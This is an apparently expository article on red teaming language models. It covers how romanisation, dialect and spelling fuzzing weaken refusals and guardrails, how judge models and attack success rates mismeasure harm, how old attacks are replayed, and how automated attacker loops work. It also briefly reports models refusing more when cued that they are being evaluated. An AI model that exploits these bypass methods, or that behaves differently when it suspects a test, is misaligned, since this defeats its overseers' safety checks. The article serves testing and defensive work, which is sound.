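# Automated and human red teaming of language models: dialect, local harms and severity grading

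## Red teaming and the tasks it consists of

Red teaming means testing a language model with inputs designed to make it produce harmful output. The term comes from security work, where a "red team" plays the attacker against its own side. The model being tested is called the target model. Developers red team a model before release, when failures are easier to fix, and ideally again after every change. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) includes testing by "people or AI" in its definition, and much of the work has moved from people to AI. A program can now write the inputs, send them, and score the outputs, while people read a small part of the results. Many practitioners think some tasks still need people, particularly writing authentic dialect, recognising harms specific to a place, and judging how bad an output is.

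### Origins in 2022

The reference points for the two approaches are two papers from 2022, though the models they tested are now outdated. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one model write questions, let a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answer them, and used a classifier to flag offensive answers. Of half a million questions, 3.7% drew offensive replies, a total of 18,444. They presented their method as a complement to manual testing. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk models into saying something bad. They collected 38,961 attempts, about 80% of them from some 50 workers, and chose to let the workers decide what counted as "harmful". When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, they and the original attackers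 agreed only weakly on which attacks had succeeded. Fleiss's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.32, or 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no.

### One test from start to finish

In an invented example, a user in Singapore with a spare room to let asks a chatbot, in Singlish, to write an advertisement that turns away tenants of one ethnic group. Singlish, Singapore's English-based vernacular, is a dialect, which is a regional or social variety of a language with its own words, grammar and spelling habits. It has borrowed from Malay, Tamil and several Chinese languages, so a message in it may also involve code-mixing, the use of two or more languages within one utterance. The border between dialect and code-mixing is blurry, but a Malay word that every Singlish speaker uses is part of the dialect, while a whole Malay clause in an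 English sentence is code-mixing.

A tester who wants to know how a target model handles this request must first decide which harms to look for. Testers usually use a harm taxonomy, a fixed list of the harm categories that a test covers, such as hate speech, self-harm or fraud. The rental request presumably belongs under discrimination, if the list has that category and defines it to include housing. People choose the categories, but they seldom draw up a new list. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 53 reused an existing taxonomy, 19 had none and only 4 proposed their own. Microsoft's red team instead starts with what a product can do and where people will use it, then works back from the possible damage to the attacks worth trying, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*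 (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). A model can also help by brainstorming specific goals for an attacker, as OpenAI has had GPT-4T do, though in OpenAI's worked example the model started from a broad category that was already set, illicit advice.

The next task is writing the input. Someone from Singapore could type the rental request in a minute. Automated attack generation, in which a program or another language model writes such inputs, could produce thousands of versions with little more effort. Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT, for instance, can re-encode a prompt, have a model vary it, and run ready-made attack strategies. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a pipeline that writes more than 100 test cases for each area of risk, sends them and collects the responses with no person involved.

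The source of the first examples is less settled. One practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) thinks that human experts have to supply the seed cases wherever a domain has no data yet. Perez and colleagues generated their half million questions without any hand-written examples, but the classifier that flagged the failures was trained on conversations that people wrote, so the method still relied on human work at a different step. Some teams also divide the writing between programs and people. In *STAR* (2024), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues had a program generate the assignment (which rule to break, how hard to push, which group to target) and had people conduct the conversation. Their 227 red teamers produced 8,360 dialogues, averaging about 16 turns each.

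A script can send a finished input to the target model and store the output, and this is the one step for which nobody seems to want people. The tester needs to know whether the system includes a guardrail, a separate classifier that screens inputs or outputs for harm, because a blocked request is little evidence of how the model itself would have answered. One run is rarely enough, since models generate text with some randomness. When Bullwinkel and colleagues probed an image generator for gender bias, they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

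Then someone or something has to decide whether each output is harmful. A person can read the advertisement. The simplest substitute is keyword matching, which searches the output for refusal phrases and counts everything else as a successful attack. A classifier trained on labelled examples works better. A judge model is a language model that labels or scores the target model's outputs, usually by following written instructions. In the papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 used a classifier, 35 a judge model, 14 keyword matching and 13 human annotation, with some overlap, so most published work already does this step without people. Bullwinkel and colleagues find judge models good enough for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, where Microsoft uses specialists. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* describes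 a pipeline in which a judge model scores everything and experts review the critical findings. This saves much reading, but experts will presumably never see a harm that the judge model scores as trivial.

Severity is how bad a harmful output is. A polished discriminatory advertisement that a landlord could post unchanged and a vague remark about "suitable" tenants might both count as failures, but a developer would want to fix the first one sooner. OpenAI asks its outside testers to record a risk level, such as low, medium or high, and how they arrived at it, as Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. A judge model can also assign the level if it has a rubric. Some scales look like severity grades but measure something else. STAR's four-point scale, from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken", measures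 the rater's confidence that the model violated a rule. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, crowdworkers rated from 0 to 4 how successful they thought their own attacks were. That team also asked workers how harmful the replies were, but dropped the answers because they saw no clear signal in them.

Fixing the model starts with deciding what the rules should be. According to Ahmad and colleagues, after a round of testing OpenAI checks whether an existing policy covers each finding. If none does, the company has to write a new policy or change what it wants the model to do. For example, someone would have to decide whether a landlord's stated "preference" counts as discrimination before engineers could train the model to refuse it.

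Retesting is much easier to automate. Regression replay means rerunning previously successful attacks on a new version of the model, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends turning every attack that testers discover into an automated test that each release must pass. OpenAI went somewhat further with its image generator DALL-E 3. It had GPT-4 write more prompts like those from human testers, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused or adequately rewrote the ones that violated policy. Microsoft repeated the full cycle of attacking and repairing its Phi-3 models several times.

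### Attack success rate

Testers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts whose output an evaluator counts as harmful:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{attempts whose output the evaluator counts as harmful}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

Suppose a tester prepares five rental requests, each asking for a different kind of advertisement, and sends each one four times, for a total of 20 attempts. A keyword matcher finds no refusal phrase in 12 of the outputs, giving an ASR of 60%. A judge model instructed to look for hateful language counts 4, or 20%. A reader from Singapore, who also notices the advertisements that exclude the group through hints, counts 9, or 45%. All three rates come from the same 20 outputs, so the target model's behavior was the same in each case.

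Those numbers are made up, but real gaps can be larger. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks that translate requests into less common languages. Across 150 combinations of request and model, keyword matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a judge model gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the final replies from one target model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal and does no harm. Part of the gap may also come from how each procedure picked among several replies. Wan and colleagues avoided this problem by giving eight evaluators identical outputs, and still got rates from 1.9% to 7.7%.

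A judge model with a respectable accuracy does not solve the problem. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected result as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where α is the true share of harmful outputs, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of harmful outputs that the evaluator catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. In their worked example two models both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The expected ASR is nevertheless 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other. Working backwards, the judge must catch 76% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flag 16% of the harmless ones on the first model, against 90% and 30% on the second. The same arithmetic applies to a single model in two dialects.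 If a judge model misses more of the harm when the output is in Singlish, and makes no more false alarms to compensate, the target model will look safer in Singlish than it is.

The denominator can change as well. Many papers count goals instead of attempts, and a goal succeeds if any attempt at it does. If the Singaporean reader's 9 harmful outputs fall under four of the five requests, the ASR is 45% by attempts and 80% by goals. More attempts alone can raise the score when goals are counted. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack that works 1% of the time reaches about 60% after 90 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high-randomness setting and reached an ASR of 83%. Automation makes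 extra attempts easy, so a program and a person are hard to compare on goals unless both get the same number of tries. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that an ASR describes only the session in which it was measured and suggest repeating the test to get a rough benchmark.

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives the lack of a standard definition of success as a reason for automation to complement human judgement rather than replace it. This doesn't quite follow, because people without a shared definition also disagree, as the kappa of 0.32 in the study by Ganguli and colleagues suggests.

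### The question, and the rental advertisement as a test of it

The rental request can expose a weakness at three places in the sequence, one of which is the wording of the input. Authentic dialect is text that speakers of the dialect accept as something one of them would write in that situation. A model asked for Singlish might write standard English with a few particles added at the ends of sentences. The difference between authentic and imitated dialect may not affect the target model. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch and found that refusals learned from English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well, but they left open whether the same holds for languages with less training data.

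Recognising the harm is a separate difficulty. The advertisement could exclude the group without naming it, for example through a condition about what tenants may cook. Readers who know the local rental market could understand the condition's meaning, while everyone else would see an ordinary house rule. This is a local harm, an output whose harmfulness depends on the law, history, groups or customs of a particular place. Weidinger and colleagues report, from reading a sample, that STAR raters who belonged to the targeted group objected more often than others when a dialogue only alluded to that group. A grader who recognises the exclusion still has to judge its severity, which may depend on what the law forbids and how hard it already is for that group to find a room.

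The claim that red teaming needs people is therefore too general to test. It is more useful to test one task at a time, by giving it to a program or model, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the set of harmful outputs found or the severity assigned to them changes. A higher ASR is not enough to show either change. Perez and colleagues also trained their question-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each offensive reply it drew. In the most aggressive setting, the rate of offensive replies rose from 3.7% to over 40%, but 78% of the model's questions then contained the same word because it had settled on one pattern that worked.

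## Transliteration, misspelling and replay of known failures

Machines are especially well suited to writing a request in another script, misspelling it, and sending an old attack to a new version of a model. In each case a person has already decided that the request is harmful, and the change should not affect that decision. A landlord's request for an advertisement that turns away one ethnic group is discriminatory in standard Hindi script, and it is still discriminatory in Latin letters or with two typing errors. So the tester already knows that the target model should not help, and nobody has to judge the request again.

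This known-answer property predates ChatGPT. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems*, state it as a rule for testing any language system: if the system should treat two versions of a text alike, the edited version keeps the original's label. They report that early attack methods put no limits on the edits and counted any loss of accuracy as a success. The edits often changed the meaning of the text, and therefore the correct answer, so the attacks looked more successful than they were.

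The property specifies what the model should do, but a person or a judge model still has to read each reply to determine what the model actually did, and will still make mistakes. The comparison is cleaner, though, because the two versions of each request differ only in spelling.

### Transliteration

Transliteration means writing the same words in another script. A Hindi speaker who types "aap kaise hain" ("how are you?") is writing Hindi in Latin letters, and many people write this way most of the time. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Latin letters. A tester who sends only native-script Hindi would miss most messages like these.

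The simplest transliteration program uses a mapping table that replaces each character with a fixed equivalent. Buckwalter's scheme for Arabic, for example, pairs every Arabic letter with one Latin character. Ordinary users don't follow such a table. For *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects*, Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2026) asked speakers from Algeria, Egypt, Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia to write everyday words of their own dialects in Latin letters. They collected about 21 answers for each of 210 words. On average, a word had 3.8 different spellings in Lebanon and 6.6 in Algeria. Of 25 Egyptian answers for "law", 13 were "qanoon", and the others were "qanon", "kanoon", "kanon", "qanun" and "qanuun".

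Some of this variety comes from sounds that English and French lack, for which writers use digits such as 3 and 7. Some comes from short vowels, which Arabic script usually leaves out. People writing in Latin letters include them or not as they please, so "my love" can be "7abibi", "7bibi" or "7bbi". Habits also differ by country, so the digit 8 stands for a "gh" sound in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia but an "h" in Algeria and Morocco. A single table for all of Arabic would therefore produce only one spelling per word, and some of those spellings would be wrong in some countries.

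A trained model can learn the variation if it has examples. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) describes a set of 2.7 million pairs for converting romanised text back into native script, about 1.8 million of them Hindi. It also notes that no large, well-organised corpus records the spellings people actually use. If people supplied counts like those of Keleg and colleagues, a program could choose "qanoon" about half the time and the rarer spellings in proportion to their counts.

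General-purpose language models can also write romanised text, though not reliably. Sharma and colleagues had four models rewrite 142 English question-answer pairs in romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. Gemini 2.5 Flash left native-script characters in 24 of its 142 Telugu answers. Qwen3.5-35B left the English answer unchanged 16 times for Telugu and 19 times for Kannada. A few lines of code can catch both faults by checking for native-script characters and comparing the output with the source.

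Similarity scores are a worse check. Sharma and colleagues used one that measures how close an output's meaning is to the English original. When Qwen copied the English unchanged, the output scored 1.0, while its genuine romanised Telugu averaged 0.67. A team that kept only high-scoring transliterations would therefore keep the failures. Stiff or unidiomatic wording is even harder to detect automatically. When native speakers gave 72 of the answers marks out of 12, a judge model's marks differed from theirs by about 4 points on average. The size of that gap is uncertain for ordinary output, because there was only one reader per language and the researchers had picked many of the 72 answers because something looked wrong with them.

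### What romanised requests do to safety

The largest paired comparison is in Bangla. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) took 2,049 test prompts from six existing datasets, carried over the datasets' labels by fixed rules, and prepared each prompt in Bangla script, in Latin letters, and code-mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. Six language models labelled 47.0% of the unsafe prompts as safe in Bangla script, 49.1% in the code-mixed form and 63.4% in Latin letters. Two of three guardrails also did much worse on Latin letters than on Bangla script. PolyGuard missed 60.4% of unsafe prompts instead of 32.7%, and IndicGuard missed 62.9% instead of 30.3%. The third, Llama Guard 3, did slightly better on Latin letters, missing 51.8% instead of 57.3%.

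Misreading a prompt as safe does not always lead to a harmful answer, so Kabir and colleagues also had the six models reply to the 1,351 unsafe prompts. Average harmful compliance was similar in Bangla script (35.8%) and Latin letters (34.0%), but the rates for individual models differed a good deal between the two scripts. The last two columns of the table below cover prompts that are insulting or prejudiced but ask for nothing dangerous. The right response to these is a safe, useful answer.

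| Model | Harmful compliance, Bangla script | Harmful compliance, romanised | Suitable answers to merely offensive prompts, Bangla script | Suitable answers to merely offensive prompts, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2% | 40.5% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3% | 41.1% | 80.3% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% | 53.0% | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3% | 29.6% | 76.4% | 73.3% |
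| Command A+ | 32.0% | 17.8% | 71.0% | 25.2% |
| TigerLLM | 39.8% | 21.9% | 75.8% | 32.8% |

Command A+ and TigerLLM became less harmful when prompts were written in Latin letters, but they also stopped giving suitable answers to prompts that deserved one. Kabir and colleagues suggest that these two models failed to understand the input, which seems right. In the four models that evidently still understood it, mean harmful compliance rose from about 35.8% to 41.1%. An average over all six models hides this rise because it includes the two that became less harmful.

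The exact size of the effect is uncertain. A translation model romanised the text and nobody checked its output by hand, so bad transliteration may explain some of the losses. Judge models scored the replies, and the main two agreed on whether a reply was suitable in 81.9% of cases, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.56. None of the six models tested is a current flagship.

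*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) reports a contrary result. Across 12 models and 12 South Asian languages, attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.755 in native script, 0.416 in Latin letters and 0.488 when lines in the two scripts alternated. The lower rates may not mean that romanisation protects models, because the text inside these attacks was harmless material from Wikipedia, wrapped in the kind of instructions attackers use. Each model also had to state in a fixed format whether it would comply, refuse or abstain. "Comply" counted as a successful attack, and a garbled reply as abstaining.

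So no one had judged the underlying request harmful, and the known-answer property had no harmful verdict to carry over. A model that struggles with romanised Odia, or with the format while reading Odia, would score as safer. When Pattnayak and Chowdhuri dropped the fixed format, nearly every attack on the harmless material succeeded, which suggests the format contributed heavily to the refusals. The BanglaShield figures are better evidence about harmful requests.

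Models can also partly understand romanised text. *Script Gap* (2025) reports an average penalty of 8.6% for romanised messages in health triage, where a model sorts patients' messages by urgency. The models often identified the symptoms correctly in their written reasoning but still misclassified the message. A model could presumably understand a romanised harmful request well enough to answer it but not well enough to trigger its refusal training, which would fit the pattern in the first four rows of the table.

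### Spelling fuzzing

Spelling fuzzing automatically produces many misspelled or respelled versions of one input. The edits usually imitate typing errors. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swaps two adjacent letters, making one such change per word in 5% to 30% of the words. *perturber* (2026), a service that applies such edits on request, also covers dropped and doubled letters, missing spaces, common misspellings and phonetic slips. Each edit comes with a seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices, so anyone can reproduce the misspelling.

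Phonetic respelling means spelling a word the way it sounds, as people do in text messages. According to *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025), respelling the sensitive words in a code-mixed request can weaken a model's safety behaviour even though the model still understands the request. The proposed cause is the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads. It splits a respelled word into unfamiliar pieces, which safety training may never have linked to refusal.

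A fuzzer needs a limit on how much it may change a word. The standard measure is edit distance, the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one word into another. A swap of neighbouring letters often counts as one edit too. Even with a limit of one edit, a word of six lower-case letters allows 6 deletions, 5 swaps, 150 substitutions and 182 insertions, or 343 edits in total (a few of which give the same result). A request of twenty such words, with one edit in each of three words, has about 46 billion versions. The tester takes a sample, since a program doesn't need to send them all and a person couldn't write a useful share of them.

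The limit on changed letters should depend on the length of the word, because one wrong letter in "advertisement" is obviously a typing error but can turn "not" into "now". The fuzzed text also has to stay readable. A simple check is to have a second model restore the original spelling and to discard any version it can't restore. Since a strong model may be able to read text that most people can't, someone should also read a small sample for each type of edit. This takes perhaps an hour and doesn't need to be repeated for later versions made the same way.

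There is less evidence on misspelling than on script. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, found only a few papers that had tested large language models on misspelled text, and all reported some loss of performance. To test the effect on safety, *Latent Undertow* (2026) sent three small models clean and mistyped versions of 50 harmful requests. One kind of mistyped version contained a mix of typical typing errors, and another had an error in every second word. In 27 of 294 usable pairs (9.2%), the model refused one version and answered the other. It refused only the mistyped version in 12 of these pairs and only the clean version in the other 15, most of which had an error in every second word.

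An attack success rate would hardly register this. It would rise by about one percentage point, while nearly a tenth of the individual verdicts changed. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, considers only the pairs that changed and compares the two directions:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|15-12|-1)^2}{15+12} \approx 0.15$$

The value is below 3.84, the threshold for significance at the usual 5% level, so there is no sign here that typing errors make models more compliant overall. They may only make the outcome less predictable. Some of the 27 changes could also come from the ordinary randomness of generation, and sending the clean requests twice would give a baseline for that. The 15 new failures are still useful to a tester, because in each case a model refused the clean request but answered a version that anyone could type by accident.

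### Edits that break the known answer

The case for automating these tasks depends on the original verdict still applying after the text is edited. That verdict can stop applying, or still apply but mislead, in at least three ways.

Altering a request can keep a model from understanding it. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, gave five small models 300 harmful requests in plain English and in six altered forms. A judge model sorted the 10,500 replies into harmful compliance, safe response, failure to understand, and unclear. When digits replaced some of the letters and a couple of emojis were added, harmful compliance fell from 22.87% to 2.40%, while failures to understand rose from 0.27% to 36.47%. Using only two categories would have hidden these failures and suggested a great improvement in safety. One model took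 a respelled "step-by-step" for the dimensions of an image. Of the 343 replies that had been harmful in plain English, 242 became misunderstandings under this respelling and only 67 became safe responses.

Mistral 7B produced 85% of the harmful replies, so the pooled rates mostly describe that one model. The share of misunderstandings is also probably somewhat too high, because a human annotator who checked 29 "failure to understand" labels on the most heavily altered text confirmed 19 and thought 6 were safe responses. Even with a third of them removed, misunderstandings would far outnumber the harmful replies that remained.

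Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, found the same problem with whole languages. They required four small models to answer harmful requests in Chinese or Hindi and audited the harmless replies. Only 40.0% of these were genuine refusals. In 51.5%, the model either gave the language as its reason for not answering or produced an unusable reply.

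Testers can solve much of this by recording "did not understand" as a separate outcome and by putting harmless questions through the same edit. If the model answers a harmless question in digit-laden spelling, its failure to answer a harmful one is more likely to be a refusal. Maddula had no such controls and names this as a limitation. In the Bangla study, the merely offensive prompts partly served as controls and revealed the trouble with Command A+ and TigerLLM.

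An edit can also produce a different word. Dropping an apostrophe is among the most common typing errors, and *perturber* notes that it can turn "it's" into "its". That is harmless in most sentences, but changing "do not" to "do now" reverses an instruction. A program can reject any edit that produces a dictionary word, which removes most of the danger in English.

It works less well for romanised text, because there is no complete dictionary and many different words unavoidably share a spelling. Keleg and colleagues point out that "matar" can be the Arabic for "airport" or "rain", because Latin letters merge distinctions that the Arabic script keeps. A request about an airport might be alarming where the same request about rain is not, so the stored verdict may assume one meaning when the model reasonably took the other. The other words usually make the meaning clear, so this matters most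 for short requests.

Finally, a program can follow its rules correctly and produce a spelling that no user would type. The request is as harmful as before, so the known answer holds. What suffers is the estimate of how often real users would meet the failure. IndicJR relied on standardised transliteration and BanglaShield on a translation model, and both papers acknowledge that the results may differ from what people write. Readers do notice such things. When Keleg and colleagues showed ten speakers romanised sentences without any country-specific words, most of them accepted over 90% of the spellings from their own country and could often tell that others came from elsewhere. (Respelling also leaves vocabulary and grammar as they were, so it does not turn standard text into dialect.)

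How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Tan and colleagues distinguish average-case tests, which estimate how a system performs on the variation it will normally receive, from worst-case tests, which are meant to find the most damaging variant. An average-case test needs realistic spellings in realistic proportions, but a worst-case test can use any input that somebody could send, because a determined attacker does not care whether the spelling looks natural. The BanglaShield rates are therefore good evidence that a weakness exists, but weaker evidence of how often a user in Dhaka would encounter it.

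### Regression replay

In regression replay, a machine resends old attacks unchanged. Srivastava and colleagues argue that red teaming has to be cyclical, particularly when the application's structure changes. Few teams would have enough people to retype thousands of old attacks after every update, and people would introduce small differences if they tried.

To make a rerun comparable with the original test, a team has to store the input character by character, because copying can strip out the invisible characters that some altered inputs contain. It also has to store the settings, including the system prompt, the randomness, the maximum length and whether a guardrail was on. The record should also include the reply, the verdict, and the versions of the judge model and its instructions.

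Generation settings can affect the results. Maddula also tested a sixth model, GPT-OSS 20B, and ran part of that test with different generation settings. Of the 2,100 replies in the whole test, 490 were empty, all from that part, and they included every reply to the 300 encoded requests. When Maddula reran 46 of the affected prompts without a length limit, all 46 replies contained text. A simple count of harmful outputs would have recorded the empty replies as passes. Maddula left the model out of the main analysis.

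The next difficulty is chance. Suppose a team sends attacks to a new model 200 times and sees no failures. If each trial is independent and fails with probability p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^200. The highest p that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.0149$$

Two hundred trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. At a 1.5% failure rate, a service that receives a million such requests would fail on 15,000 of them.

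A stored attack that works 10% of the time has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of never succeeding in 20 runs. The team needs 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%, or 299 runs if the attack works 1% of the time. A team that runs each stored attack only once will miss most of the attacks that work only occasionally.

The same arithmetic undermines the earlier rule that each release must pass every stored test. If each of 500 stored attacks still works 1% of the time, the chance that a model passes all 500 tests in a single run is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. A team that applied the rule strictly would block nearly every release, while a team that reran failures until they passed would block none, even with the same model. A sensible rule sets an acceptable failure rate for each kind of harm and requires enough runs to measure it.

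Two hundred trials are often worth less than 200. With the randomness set to zero, repeating a prompt gives nearly the same reply each time, so 200 repeats amount to little more than one trial. Even with randomness on, 20 runs of each of 10 attacks are not 200 independent facts about the model, because runs of the same attack tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians use a correction for this,

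$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where n is the number of trials, m the number of runs per attack and ρ the correlation between runs of the same attack. With n = 200, m = 20 and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 19, and the upper bound on the failure rate goes from 1.5% to roughly 15%. Two hundred respellings of a single request have the same defect. For this reason Maddula kept all the replies to one request together when estimating the uncertainty of the pooled results.

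A less obvious bias arises because attacks enter the store only after they succeed. Suppose a team has stored 100 attacks that each work 10% of the time, having caught each one on a lucky try. If it reruns them once on the same model, about 90 will fail. If the team had changed the model in the meantime, it would conclude that the change had fixed 90% of the failures, even if the change had no effect. The remedy is to rerun the attacks the same number of times on both the old and new versions and compare the fresh results.

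### How a model can look safer without being safer

An update to the judge model can lower the measured failure rate even when the target model's replies are just as harmful as before. Suppose 10% of the replies are truly harmful both before and after an update to the target model. By the formula given earlier for expected attack success rate, an old judge that catches 90% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones gives a measured rate of 18%. A new judge that catches 70% and wrongly flags 2% gives 8.8%, about half the old rate.

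Judge models differ enough that switching from one to another can affect the results. Nawal and colleagues labelled replies with GPT-4o and then with the newer GPT-5.5. The two agreed on 88.5% of the answers in one experiment and 93.3% in another, so switching between them would change about 7% to 12% of verdicts. The changes might cancel out or all go in one direction. A team that has stored the old replies can find out by regrading them with the new judge, which separates the effect of the judge from that of the model.

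Training on the stored tests has a similar effect and is harder to undo. The natural way to repair a failure is to add it to the training data, but then the model has been trained on the test. The resulting improvement can be narrow, as results for the BanglaShield classifier show. Kabir and colleagues trained versions of it on one written form at a time and scored them from 0 to 100 using macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and gives each label equal weight. The version trained only on Bangla script scored 87.2 on Bangla script but 39.4 on romanised text, a weakness that a replay suite of only Bangla-script prompts would have missed.

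Training on all three forms raised the romanised score to 84.4, which is a real gain. But the same program romanised both the training and test prompts, so part of the score may come from learning that program's spelling patterns. Testing on spellings from real users would settle the question.

Holding some tests back from training helps if a stored attack and its misspelled versions stay on the same side of the split, since a model trained on one has nearly seen the others. Kabir and colleagues kept all translations and rewordings of a prompt in the same part of their data for this reason. If a model refuses a stored attack but answers new misspellings of it produced by spelling fuzzing, it has probably learned the wording of the test.

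A model may also behave better because it can tell that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compared how often models refused harmful prompts with a cue indicating ordinary use and with one explicitly indicating an evaluation. Refusals were more frequent under the explicit evaluation cue in all 24 combinations of model and language. They rose from 63.8% to 88.9% for Qwen3-32B in Kannada, but only from 91.5% to 94.0% for Gemma-3-27B in Telugu. This comparison does not show whether a model would recognise an old, widely published attack as a test without any cue, but that seems plausible enough that a team should keep words like "benchmark" out of its prompts and settings.

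Stored tests also become less useful over time. Attackers adapt to the current model, so a suite built on last year's attacks gradually comes to cover only problems that have already been solved. Rerunning it is an easy way to check that old failures have not returned, but even a perfect score is weak evidence about new ones.

The verdict stored with the rental request may also become incorrect if a country changes its housing law or a company changes its policy on stated "preferences" for tenants, and a program will keep enforcing it until a person revises it. Spelling habits change as well. Ten of the Egyptians whom Keleg and colleagues surveyed had stopped writing Arabic in Latin letters, compared with at most one person in each of the other four countries. The sample was small and mostly young, but it suggests that a romanised Egyptian test set from ten years ago would need rechecking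 before anyone treated its results as typical of Egyptian users today.

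## Automated search and the harms missing from its list

Replaying old attacks doesn't find new failures, so testers who want to automate the search for them usually build a loop. An attacking model receives a goal, such as getting the target model to write an advertisement that turns away one ethnic group, and proposes an input. A script sends the input to the target model, a judge model scores the reply, and the attacking model uses the score to write a better input. The loop ends when the judge model scores a reply as a success or the budget runs out.

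In the simplest version, the attacking model revises its attempts with the earlier ones and their scores in its prompt. A team can also use the scores to train the attacking model, as Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) did with a small model of 8 billion parameters in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. A larger model first turned each goal into specific examples, general ways of disguising the request, and a rubric for the judge model. The attacking model then earned a low reward if its output contained no usable attack, a slightly higher one for a proper attack that failed, and a high one for a success. It also got better at pursuing goals that were absent from its training, but somebody still has to state each new goal in words. The agent in *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) works out its own scenarios, but the user still has to supply a risk category or a test scenario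 to start from.

Rewarding success alone tends to make the attacks more alike. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacking model three times and tested it on 26 harmful behaviours. After training, its attacks on the same behaviour were only 61% to 63% as varied as before, while its success rate kept rising. The loss of variety passed Tava's threshold only at the last of three checks, so a shorter trial would have missed it. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that an attacker rewarded equally for each of the many kinds of harm a general safety classifier may recognise could learn to elicit only profanity.

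### Comparisons with human attackers

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges from Crucible, a free website where people practice attacking chatbots. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who worked entirely by hand.

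A machine could verify success on these challenges. In many of them, the user has to make a chatbot reveal a secret string, and the site confirms the solution with a cryptographically signed token. No person or judge model has to decide whether a reply is harmful, so an attacking program gets fully reliable feedback. This kind of check doesn't work for a discriminatory advertisement, which contains no secret string to detect.

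Users also chose their own method, which makes the two groups hard to compare. People who write scripts are presumably more skilled and determined than people who try a few messages and leave. Mulla and colleagues counted users who combined manual work with scripts as automated, and these made up 187 of the 347 automated cases. Their sorting procedure started by labelling every session of ten or fewer requests as manual, so users who gave up at once mostly lowered the manual success rate. A bias in the other direction arises because users have little reason to script a challenge that takes two minutes. Scripts were therefore more common on hard challenges, which should have lowered the automated rate. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge the selection problem but can't measure its net effect from their data.

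The number of attempts differed too. Mulla and colleagues give averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual one. The automated average can't be right for all 868 automated sessions, since it would imply more attempts than the whole dataset contains, but the totals leave room for about 72 per session. Across the site, 1.97% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance independently, 8 attempts would succeed about 15% of the time and 72 attempts about 76% of the time. Persistence alone could therefore produce a larger gap than the one on Crucible. (People who solved a challenge by hand were also quick about it, with a median of 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 minutes for automated solutions.)

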